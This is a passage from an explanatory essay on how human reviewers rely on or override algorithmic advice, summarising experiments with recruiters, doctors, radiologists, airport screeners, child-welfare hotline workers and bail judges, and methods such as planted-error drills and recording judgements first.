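Both findings can be true because a small influence adds up when it always goes in the same direction. Suppose that recruiters deciding alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of otherwise similar applicants. If the software favours the man in every pair and changes only five decisions, they will choose the woman in 47. They have ignored the advice in almost every case, but as a group they now prefer men. Random mistakes in the advice would partly cancel out. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a later summary from the EU Policy Lab, stresses that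 people were just as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one, which could also be true if they followed neither very much.

According to the early page, the professionals ignored the advice in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Their preferences did affect their choices, but by about the same amount with either version of the software as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. That conclusion fits the average recruiter, but an applicant could still lose the job because of one of the five changed decisions.

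Whether the generic version's advice counts as "wrong" depends on the measure used. In the researchers' checks, it correctly predicted performance in the hiring task 91 per cent of the time, against about 85 per cent for the fair version. A manager who scored reviewers only on correct predictions would therefore treat overriding the generic version as under-reliance, even when the reviewer did so to avoid discriminating. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

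The "job" in this experiment was mental arithmetic, and the professionals saw only six characteristics of each applicant, without a CV or a face. They therefore probably had fewer reasons to disagree with the software than a recruiter usually has.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes and kept the label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors learned how their decisions turned out, unlike the recruiters and teachers. The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

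The classification was meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
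|---|---|---|
| Share of "high" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors treated "high" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

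The way the doctors used the label helps explain why they didn't learn from the outcomes that it was wrong. At the average rates in the second experiment, a doctor gives the drug to about 23 of the 30 "high" patients, and about 16 of them recover. She gives it to 11 of the 30 "low" patients, and about 8 recover. Because she sees twice as many recoveries after treatment in the "high" group, she could easily conclude that the drug suits them better. To check, she would have to compare recovery rates, including the rate among untreated patients, but she has only six or seven untreated "high" patients. By acting on the label, she has produced evidence that seems to confirm it. Likewise, if a child-welfare office mostly visits high-scoring families, most of the neglect it finds will be in those families, whether or not the score predicts neglect.

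It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the label at first. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the system, and Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason to object. It is worrying, though, that seeing 60 outcomes did so little to change their minds. Each doctor saw noisy evidence, because chance alone can easily produce a ten-point difference in recovery rates in groups this small. But chance would have misled some doctors in each direction, and on average they erred toward the label.

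In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the doctors how reliable the AI seemed. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Doctors who thought it more reliable were not detectably more influenced by its labels, and neither were those with a more positive view of AI in general.

Nobody in these experiments saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human specialist, so the results don't show that doctors defer to AI in particular. The same researchers got much the same results in an earlier version with ordinary internet users. The doctors came from an online survey panel and reported their own profession. They saw no patient histories or test results that might have made them doubt a label.

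### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from real software with real weaknesses. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers assigned them to see the software's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither as well. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had assessed the same patients, as the correct answer.

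The software was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to those predictions but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the software never used, made their estimates slightly more accurate.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared estimates that the same radiologist gave for the same patient with and without the software. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present, because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added together on that scale. The model that fitted best was roughly:

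log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

If the software's evidence were independent of the radiologists' own, an ideal reader would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the software's evidence about a quarter of that weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect.

Seeing the predictions made participants less accurate when the software was uncertain. Underweighting good advice can't by itself explain this, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth than if she hadn't adjusted it at all. The researchers attribute the drop to a different mistake, which is that the radiologists behaved as if the software's prediction were a second, independent opinion. Both estimates are based on the same X-ray, so much of the information in the prediction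 is already in the radiologist's own estimate.

For example, suppose a condition affects 20 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, decides it is probably harmless, and puts the probability of disease at 10 per cent. The software gives 40 per cent. Since this is above the usual rate, she treats it as new evidence of disease, and under the formula her estimate rises to about 16 per cent. But the software may have reacted to the same shadow she has already considered. An ideal reader who knew this might keep the estimate at 10 per cent or even lower it. In the data, radiologists typically raised their estimates when the software gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, whereas the ideal reader would have lowered them.

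These losses cancelled out the gains in cases where the software was confident that a condition was absent. Individual results varied widely around the average, and 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the software. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but those who judged their own accuracy more realistically tended to gain more.

Physicians may make similarly poor use of a chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The comparison is less direct than in radiology, because a physician using a chatbot sees only the answers to the questions she asks.

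### How people can trust advice too much and too little

The right amount of weight to give the advice differs greatly between these tasks. The teachers had the answer key, so the suggested grade deserved no weight and any pull towards the 5 was a mistake. The radiologists had an ambiguous image and advice from software that was better than most of them, so a weight of 0.26 was too low. Somebody who always moves part of the way towards any advice will therefore look gullible in the grading experiment and stubborn in the radiology one.

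People's knowledge of the subject also affects how they respond to advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices tended to follow even poor advice. The doctors who kept believing a meaningless label were qualified and had about 12 years of experience on average, but they were novices in that experiment. "Lyndsay syndrome" was an invented disease, so they knew no more than anyone else about who responds to a new drug for it. Something similar may happen at work when a system gives advice on a question outside the reviewer's training, as when a caseworker reads a score built from hospital data.

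The same person can make both mistakes. A radiologist who gives the software too little weight overall can still abandon a sound judgement about a particular patient because of it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed the radiologists' estimates and found that fairly certain predictions changed those estimates most when they contradicted a strong opinion. Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing the predictions made radiologists less accurate in cases where, without the predictions, they had been confident that a condition was absent.

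This makes general advice to staff risky. Telling the radiologists to be more sceptical would have made them neglect the software even more when it was right. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would usually be better to let either the radiologist or the software decide a case alone than to have a radiologist decide with the software's help, unless training can correct how radiologists combine the software's advice with their own judgement. Hospitals that divided cases this way might make fewer errors, but no reviewer could override the software in the cases it decided.

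### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A common proposal is to have the system give its reasons, so that reviewers can spot bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants were no better at overriding wrong advice when it came with an explanation. They did follow correct advice more often, in 74.6 per cent of cases instead of 69.9, but the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The explanations may just have made people slightly more willing to agree, which helps when the system is mostly right.

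*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested several kinds of explanation and looked at when people changed their first answers. People still switched in about a third of the cases where the advice was wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they failed to switch about half the time. Experience with AI didn't help them correct these wrong answers. People with experience switched to the right answer 47.1 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for people without it.

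Reviewers may also like explanations without using them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations, and some said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Eye-tracking confirmed that participants looked at them. But they accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The extra time they spent looking at the explanation came partly from time spent looking at the shift plan, so they could miss an error that is visible in the plan but not mentioned in the explanation.

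The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not compare advice with and without explanations, but its software displayed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. Users of the generic version could see plus signs next to "male" and minus signs next to "female". The professionals' choices shifted towards men even though this display showed about as clearly as an explanation could why the advice was objectionable.

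An explanation can help only if the reviewer has something to compare it with and a reason to do so. The caseworker in the earlier example could check "no adult male in household" against the call notes, which mention that the father has moved back in. The explanation "low score due to stable school attendance" would be true but wouldn't help her find what the system had missed.

### What laboratory experiments cannot show

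Every grade the teachers saw was wrong, and so was the whole classification the doctors used. Errors are much rarer at work, which makes the results hard to transfer. A reviewer who meets one error in 200 cases may stop looking for errors, so her rate of catching them could be much lower than in an experiment. Or she might catch the error because it looks so unlike the other 199 cases. An experiment in which half or all of the advice is wrong can't show which of these happens.

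Experiments also leave out most cases in which nobody knows the right answer, although panels of specialists make it possible to include some of them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested physicians only on complex cases, using software that gave good advice overall but did worse on such cases. Five specialists had scored every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician decided one case without advice, and these decisions varied widely and were often poor. So a physician who rightly distrusted the software might not have decided better without it.

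The stakes were low for the Greek teachers, who earned a charity 50 cents by completing the survey, and for the recruiters and bankers, who earned about five euros each on average. Low effort is probably not the main explanation for the radiologists' mistakes, since Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy and found no significant difference. These radiologists were also about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients. But a bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a real patient. A doctor may check more carefully when a patient could die, or follow the software more closely for fear of blame. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment with physicians, acknowledges that a web-based tool captures little of the risk in a real decision, and it leaves out the conversations doctors have with one another about a case.

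Participants also used the systems only briefly. Each teacher marked one exercise in the main task and each recruiter judged 12 pairs, while *Do as AI say* used only eight cases so that enough physicians would be willing to finish. People who use a system every day for a year may learn where it fails, or they may stop reading the file after the first few hundred correct recommendations. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had 60 patients and immediate feedback, and most did not learn that the label was useless. Real feedback is usually slower and less complete, which makes learning harder, but hospital doctors also have colleagues who may notice the problem first, and specialists who have seen the same label fail on another doctor's patient.

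## Tests inside working organisations: planted errors and judgements recorded first

An employer can avoid some problems of laboratory tests by testing its own reviewers on their normal work. It can plant errors in the system's output and see whether reviewers catch them, or ask reviewers to record their own judgement before the system shows its advice. Planting errors involves some deception and could harm real cases, while recording judgements takes more of the reviewers' time.

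### A planted error in a doctor's email

Hunter and colleagues call a test with planted errors a "reliance drill". They propose it as a standard practice but have not tested it. In their main example, which is hypothetical, doctors use a language model to draft replies to patients and can edit each draft or send it unchanged. A busy doctor may start sending drafts she has barely read.

The investigator first chooses an error, which should be small enough for a skimming reader to miss but serious enough to affect a patient's health, such as a wrong dose. The doctor must also be able to recognise the error, because otherwise missing it wouldn't show that she would have done better alone. The investigator can edit drafts by hand or instruct the model to make mistakes. When Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user, it attributed an unusual heart sound to a narrowed valve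 instead of the correct cause, a hole between two heart chambers. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly. Somebody would still have to check such errors before using them, since a model told to make a small mistake may make a dangerous one.

The next step is to assess the risks. A drill is most realistic if staff don't know when it will happen, but an unannounced drill can do harm. For the emails, Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking outgoing messages during a drill, so that missed errors don't reach patients, and letting doctors suspend drills when a reply is urgent. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

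In the drill, perhaps one draft in 1,000 contains a planted error. The investigator flags a doctor who tries to send it as potentially over-reliant, and afterwards checks that nobody came to harm. Hunter and colleagues also recommend watching for staff who become anxious about being tricked, and for people who switch to chatbots that the employer can't monitor. Doctors may also become so suspicious that they reject good drafts, so each drill should end with a conversation about what the system does well and badly.

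To correct the behaviour, the employer first tells the doctor what she missed. If she keeps missing errors, the employer sends her on a course. If many doctors miss them, the employer changes the procedure or, in an extreme case, removes the system.

A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so the investigator also needs to know how often the doctor rejects drafts that were fine. Hunter and colleagues have outlined, but not run, an experiment that takes this into account. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the students who had drills did worse overall than those who had only AI, the drills might have taught them to distrust good advice.

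### How many planted errors are enough?

A doctor who misses 5 per cent of planted errors still has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of catching 20 in a row, so a perfect score on 20 is weak evidence that her miss rate is below 5 per cent. Her chance of catching 59 in a row is just under 5 per cent. She must therefore catch all of 59 planted errors before an investigator can say with 95 per cent confidence that her miss rate is below 5 per cent.

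| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If she misses one, the investigator needs 93 planted errors to draw the same conclusion as from 59.

At one planted error per 1,000 emails, 59 errors take 59,000 emails. A doctor who sends 50 a day would need more than five years to send that many. Twenty such doctors together would need 59 working days, but their average result could hide one doctor who reads nothing. The frequency that Hunter and colleagues suggest is suitable for testing a department but far too low for testing an individual. Planting errors more often would give faster results, but it would also make errors more common than in ordinary work, which can change how well people detect them.

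### Planted threats at airports

*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle of planting targets to 1964 research on radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports have since used it on a very large scale. Their software, called threat image projection, occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer, or screener, presses a button when she suspects a threat, and the software immediately shows her whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image, so the test doesn't let a real bag through unchecked.

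In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software planted a threat image in 2.9 per cent of bags, so a screener saw 59 in about 2,000 bags. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images in half a year.

The researchers wanted to know how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, such as compulsory retraining. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, predicts how reliability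 changes when the number of images is multiplied by *k*:

new reliability = (*k* × old reliability) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Increasing the number of planted errors per caseworker from 100 to 200 raises the reliability of the scores from 0.7 to 0.82. Cutting it to 20 lowers the reliability to 0.32, so about two thirds of the variation in scores is due to chance. An office that ranked its caseworkers after 20 planted errors each would probably send some of the wrong people for retraining.

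The test also became less informative as scores rose. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because by then most screeners found nearly all the planted threats and their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job, or they may have come to recognise the images, since each of the two collections held only about 1,000 and the airport may have replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

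The researchers compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items. The odds of finding one were about one and a half times as high for a screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. The scores are therefore useful for comparing people or following a trend, but a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would catch 90 per cent of real threats.

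Planted images can also show when people tire. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) described an airport study in which, when the workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster and faster. A manager who found this pattern would have more reason to change shifts than to retrain staff.

The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners had no advice to trust or distrust. The study therefore measured how well people notice something rare, which is only part of what a reliance drill tests. A doctor checking drafts is also looking for rare errors, but each draft is fluent and appears to have solved the problem already, which may make an error harder to notice.

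### Do people learn to spot the test?

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Other items looked genuine but were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to search for these oddities, which a real bomb won't have, their scores will mostly measure how well they recognise planted images.

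The same researchers tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) by having 83 other screeners search the 600 images in a simulation. Screeners found threats shown at an odd angle about 6.5 percentage points more often, but only about one image in six had this fault, so it raised the overall detection rate by roughly one point. Objects that appeared to pass through each other made no detectable difference. The more serious problem was that many bags were too easy to search. When the researchers left out bags with little in them, the detection rate fell by about 10 points.

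This is mostly reassuring about whether staff can tell they are being tested, at least with X-ray images. It also suggests that investigators should consider where they plant an error as well as how convincing it looks. A wrong dose is probably much easier to notice in a two-line reply than in the fourth paragraph of a long one.

### Does planting errors make people more careful?

Airports plant threats partly to improve detection, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this effect in a hospital's breast-cancer screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the radiologists' normal work. About 1 per cent of cases then had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read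 all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But the radiologists missed more of the cancers when they thought a patient's life was at stake, even though they presumably had more reason to be careful then. If reviewers are also more likely to miss wrong advice when it is rare, they will catch less of it at work than most experiments suggest.

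Evans and colleagues also offer a practical answer to the objections that planted errors deceive staff and endanger real people. All 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, so they knew to expect test cases but not which cases they were. The test cases had fictitious names, and the researchers kept them out of the hospital's official results. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a test case learned then that it was a test. No radiologist reported having recognised a test case. A child-welfare office could do something similar by giving an old file new names and a deliberately wrong score, provided that somebody stopped the case before a caseworker set out to visit the fictitious family. This seems much safer than changing a real family's score.

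Evans and colleagues planted too few cancers to make them common. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried planting far more. In their second experiment, volunteers, mostly students, searched images for faint, blurry discs that stood for tumours. Adding images with planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. With these extra images, volunteers found more of the real targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 per cent, and they were no better at telling a target from the background. They had become more willing to report a target, which is the over-correction Hunter and colleagues warn about. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers without planted targets worked in pairs.

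*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies an earlier team tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these too raised false alarms. Chen and Howe cite more encouraging results, in which such bursts also made cervical-cancer screeners and airport staff better at telling targets from everything else, but they note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases. One planted error in 1,000 emails is therefore much too rare to keep a doctor alert by making errors familiar. If it helps, it will be because she knows a test could come at any time, or because the feedback teaches her something.

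Many employers already give staff this kind of feedback through simulated phishing emails, which are fake scam messages that test whether people click on a link. Hunter and colleagues see them as the nearest existing equivalent to reliance drills. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with ten such campaigns over eight months among more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The phishing training brought an improvement of only 1.7 per cent, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. One likely reason is that few people paid attention. HR Dive reported that about three quarters of employees spent a minute or less on the training material, and a third closed the page without engaging with it.

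The fake emails worked as a test because they showed the employer who clicked, but the correction failed. A reliance drill might do better, because checking the draft is part of the doctor's job, whereas a scam email arrives while she is busy with something else. But Hunter and colleagues first suggest a warning and then a course, which is close to what achieved so little in this trial. An employer that runs drills will probably learn more about its procedures than it can teach its staff.

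### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Investigators can plant only the errors they think of. If a child-welfare system wrongly gives low scores to families who recently moved from another county, and nobody in the office knows this, no test will include that error. A caseworker could catch every planted error and still accept these scores every week. Complaints, past mistakes and a careful review of a random sample of ordinary cases can suggest more realistic errors to plant, but only ones that somebody has already found.

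The investigator must also know that the planted output is wrong. When nobody can say what the right risk score is, the investigator can plant only something that contradicts the call notes, such as a summary that says no adult man lives in the house when the notes mention one. This would show whether the caseworker reads the notes, but not whether the caseworker can recognise a score that is wrong for reasons the notes don't mention. Those errors may matter most when the system is hard to challenge.

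### Recording the reviewer's own judgement first

An office can avoid the deception and the guesswork by using the system's real outputs and asking the caseworker for a decision before she sees each score. Researchers use this method to measure reliance, and a manager can learn from it even when nobody knows which decisions were right.

Suppose a reviewer overrides the system in only 5 of 1,000 cases, but the records show that she initially disagreed with it in 260. She abandoned her own view in the other 255. She may have been right to do so, since the system may be better than she is. But the manager now knows that her review changes almost nothing, and can examine those 255 cases more closely.

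The drawback of recording judgements first is mostly the extra time. If the caseworker needs 12 minutes to decide from the file alone and 5 when she starts from the score, asking for a first judgement in all 1,000 cases adds about 117 hours, while asking in a random tenth of them adds about 12. A sample is enough to estimate how often she defers to the score, although she may read those files more carefully because she can tell from the hidden score that they are in the sample.

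A caseworker may put little thought into her first answer if she knows that the risk score will appear in a moment, especially if her manager never looks at that answer. Long use of a system can also change what people think before they see its advice, as von Felten and colleagues found with their skewed diagnosis system. After three years with a risk score, a caseworker's unaided judgement may differ from what it was when she started.

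### Keeping the two judgements separate

If first judgements are valuable, an office could stop showing people the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied one way to do this, the hybrid confirmation tree (HCT). A person and an AI system judge the same case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe describe a similar process without AI in breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements.

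Berger and colleagues tested the HCT on ten existing datasets, not in a workplace. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they used judgements people had made without advice to work out what every possible pair of those people would have decided under the HCT. They compared the results with the decisions of people who saw the AI's advice.

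The HCT was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The gain came from how the two methods settled disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Final answer right, person saw the advice | Final answer right, second person decided |
|---|---|---|
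| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped them when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right. Because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, the HCT gained more than it lost.

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the HCT's accuracy when everybody's mistakes are unrelated, in which *h* is the accuracy of each person and *a* is that of the AI:

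HCT accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. If a caseworker is right 80 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent, the result is 92.8 per cent, which is better than the system alone.

The assumption behind that figure is too optimistic, because cases that fool the system often fool people too. With the rates in the table, the same office would get about 885 of 1,000 cases right under the HCT and about 845 if the caseworker saw the advice, while the system alone would get 900. These rates come from other tasks, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that the HCT can be clearly more accurate than giving people advice without being more accurate than the system alone.

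Nobody using the HCT can defer to the AI's advice, because nobody sees it. Yet when the AI was wrong, the HCT was 11.9 points less accurate than people who saw the advice. It also accepts any wrong answer that the first person and the AI both give. An office that cares about its total number of mistakes might reasonably adopt the HCT, but one that mainly fears a rare and disastrous error by the system should be more hesitant.

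The HCT's accuracy depends heavily on who settles the disagreements. In the datasets that allowed this comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better under the HCT than with advice when the second person came from the most accurate third, but about a point worse when the second person came from their own group. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgement and ask senior ones only about disputed cases. The HCT was more accurate than giving people advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where unaided people did little better than chance and so were poor at settling disagreements.

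### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking for a first judgement can also improve the decision, because the caseworker has to think about the file before she can agree with the score. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Other examples are a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick answer. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such methods on 200 online workers. When a simulated AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, people did better with cognitive forcing than with explanations.

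But the participants disliked the devices, which most helped people who tend to enjoy thinking hard. An office that used the devices might therefore annoy everybody and mainly help the reviewers who were already least likely to accept bad advice. Professionals with more at stake may be more patient than online workers, but the experiment can't show this.

A delay alone may not be enough. Chen and Howe note that in earlier laboratory work, making people search for longer did not reduce how many rare targets they missed. Unlike a thirty-second timer, a checklist question such as "Who lives in the house?" gives the caseworker something specific to find in the call notes. Buçinca's group has also built a system that uses probing questions to estimate how heavily a user will rely on the AI, and intervenes more often when the estimate is high. This might spare other users some of the irritation.

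## Overrides in deployed systems

Many offices already record what their software recommended and what their staff decided. Studying these records requires no deception and no extra work from reviewers, but the records rarely show which overrides were right. Researchers have partly worked around this problem in three sets of American court records and one set from a child-welfare hotline. Hotline staff used their discretion to correct a faulty score. In one of the courts, nine in ten judges did worse than the software when they overrode it.

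### A risk score that lost part of the file

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score to help child-welfare hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator. For each call, the software searches the county's records on everyone involved, estimates how likely each child is to end up in care or be the subject of another call, and displays the highest result as a number from 1 to 20. If the estimate for care is 18 or more for any child, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

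The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far too low and others too high. The fault worked much like a test with planted errors, but on real families, where planting errors deliberately would be unethical.

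Call workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the score should have been higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with scores that were too high, and investigated fewer of these calls only in the top band. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

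They could do this because they knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records themselves, where the missing history was still visible. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The screen showed no reasons for the score. A list of inputs might have revealed the zeros, but workers who saw it might also have decided they didn't need to open the records.

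The corrected score is only a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the family. There is some separate evidence that workers were right. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, and to 15 per cent of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls that workers closed.

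The earlier records suggest that workers weren't ignoring the score altogether. Before the software arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But the later rate was about as high when the displayed score was much too low, so the displayed score can't explain the whole rise. Perhaps the new tool made workers read the records more carefully. Records also change, for example when the agency identifies a different adult as the perpetrator, so some of the "correct" scores may reflect facts that nobody had at the time of the call.

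### Judges who did worse than the software

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges used software that had no known fault for them to correct. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of arrest for a new crime. The recommendation was jail for defendants who scored 6 for new crime and release for all others, often with regular check-ins. The records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

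The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to jail, or 18 per cent overall. The software still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to jail.

An override here may reflect a difference of policy. A judge who thinks that the city jails too many people will override many recommendations even if she agrees with the software about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the software at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest scores:

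effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among the same number with the lowest scores

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. If the result is positive, she did worse than the software.

The second rate is difficult to obtain because of selective labels: the judge jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so we don't know what they would have done if released. But defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar people. They released very different shares of them, from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. For all defendants together, the line gave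 a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent. The researchers then repeated this for the defendants below each score to estimate the software's misconduct rate at different release rates.

The random assignment of judges is essential. Without it, the researchers could only have calculated a range, by assuming first the best and then the worst about how every jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the software could then have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

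An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software, with a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, but that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

Angelova and colleagues also point out that the defendants whom judges released had a higher misconduct rate (15.9 per cent) than they estimate for all defendants (14.7 per cent), so the city could lower the rate by releasing everyone. But this would increase the number of cases. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 830, and about 132 of those missed court or were arrested again. Releasing all 1,000 would mean 170 fewer people in jail and about 15 more cases of misconduct, for a total of about 147.

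The main result held when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In every group of defendants they examined, such as older or younger people, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the software. Against a more sophisticated algorithm, the share rose to 95 per cent. The comparison assumes that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct, which is the only aim the law allows them at this stage. A judge who released a father so that he could keep his job would be counted as predicting misconduct poorly.

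### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. Former police officers were less likely to be in this group. Years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation and the other characteristics studied made no detectable difference.

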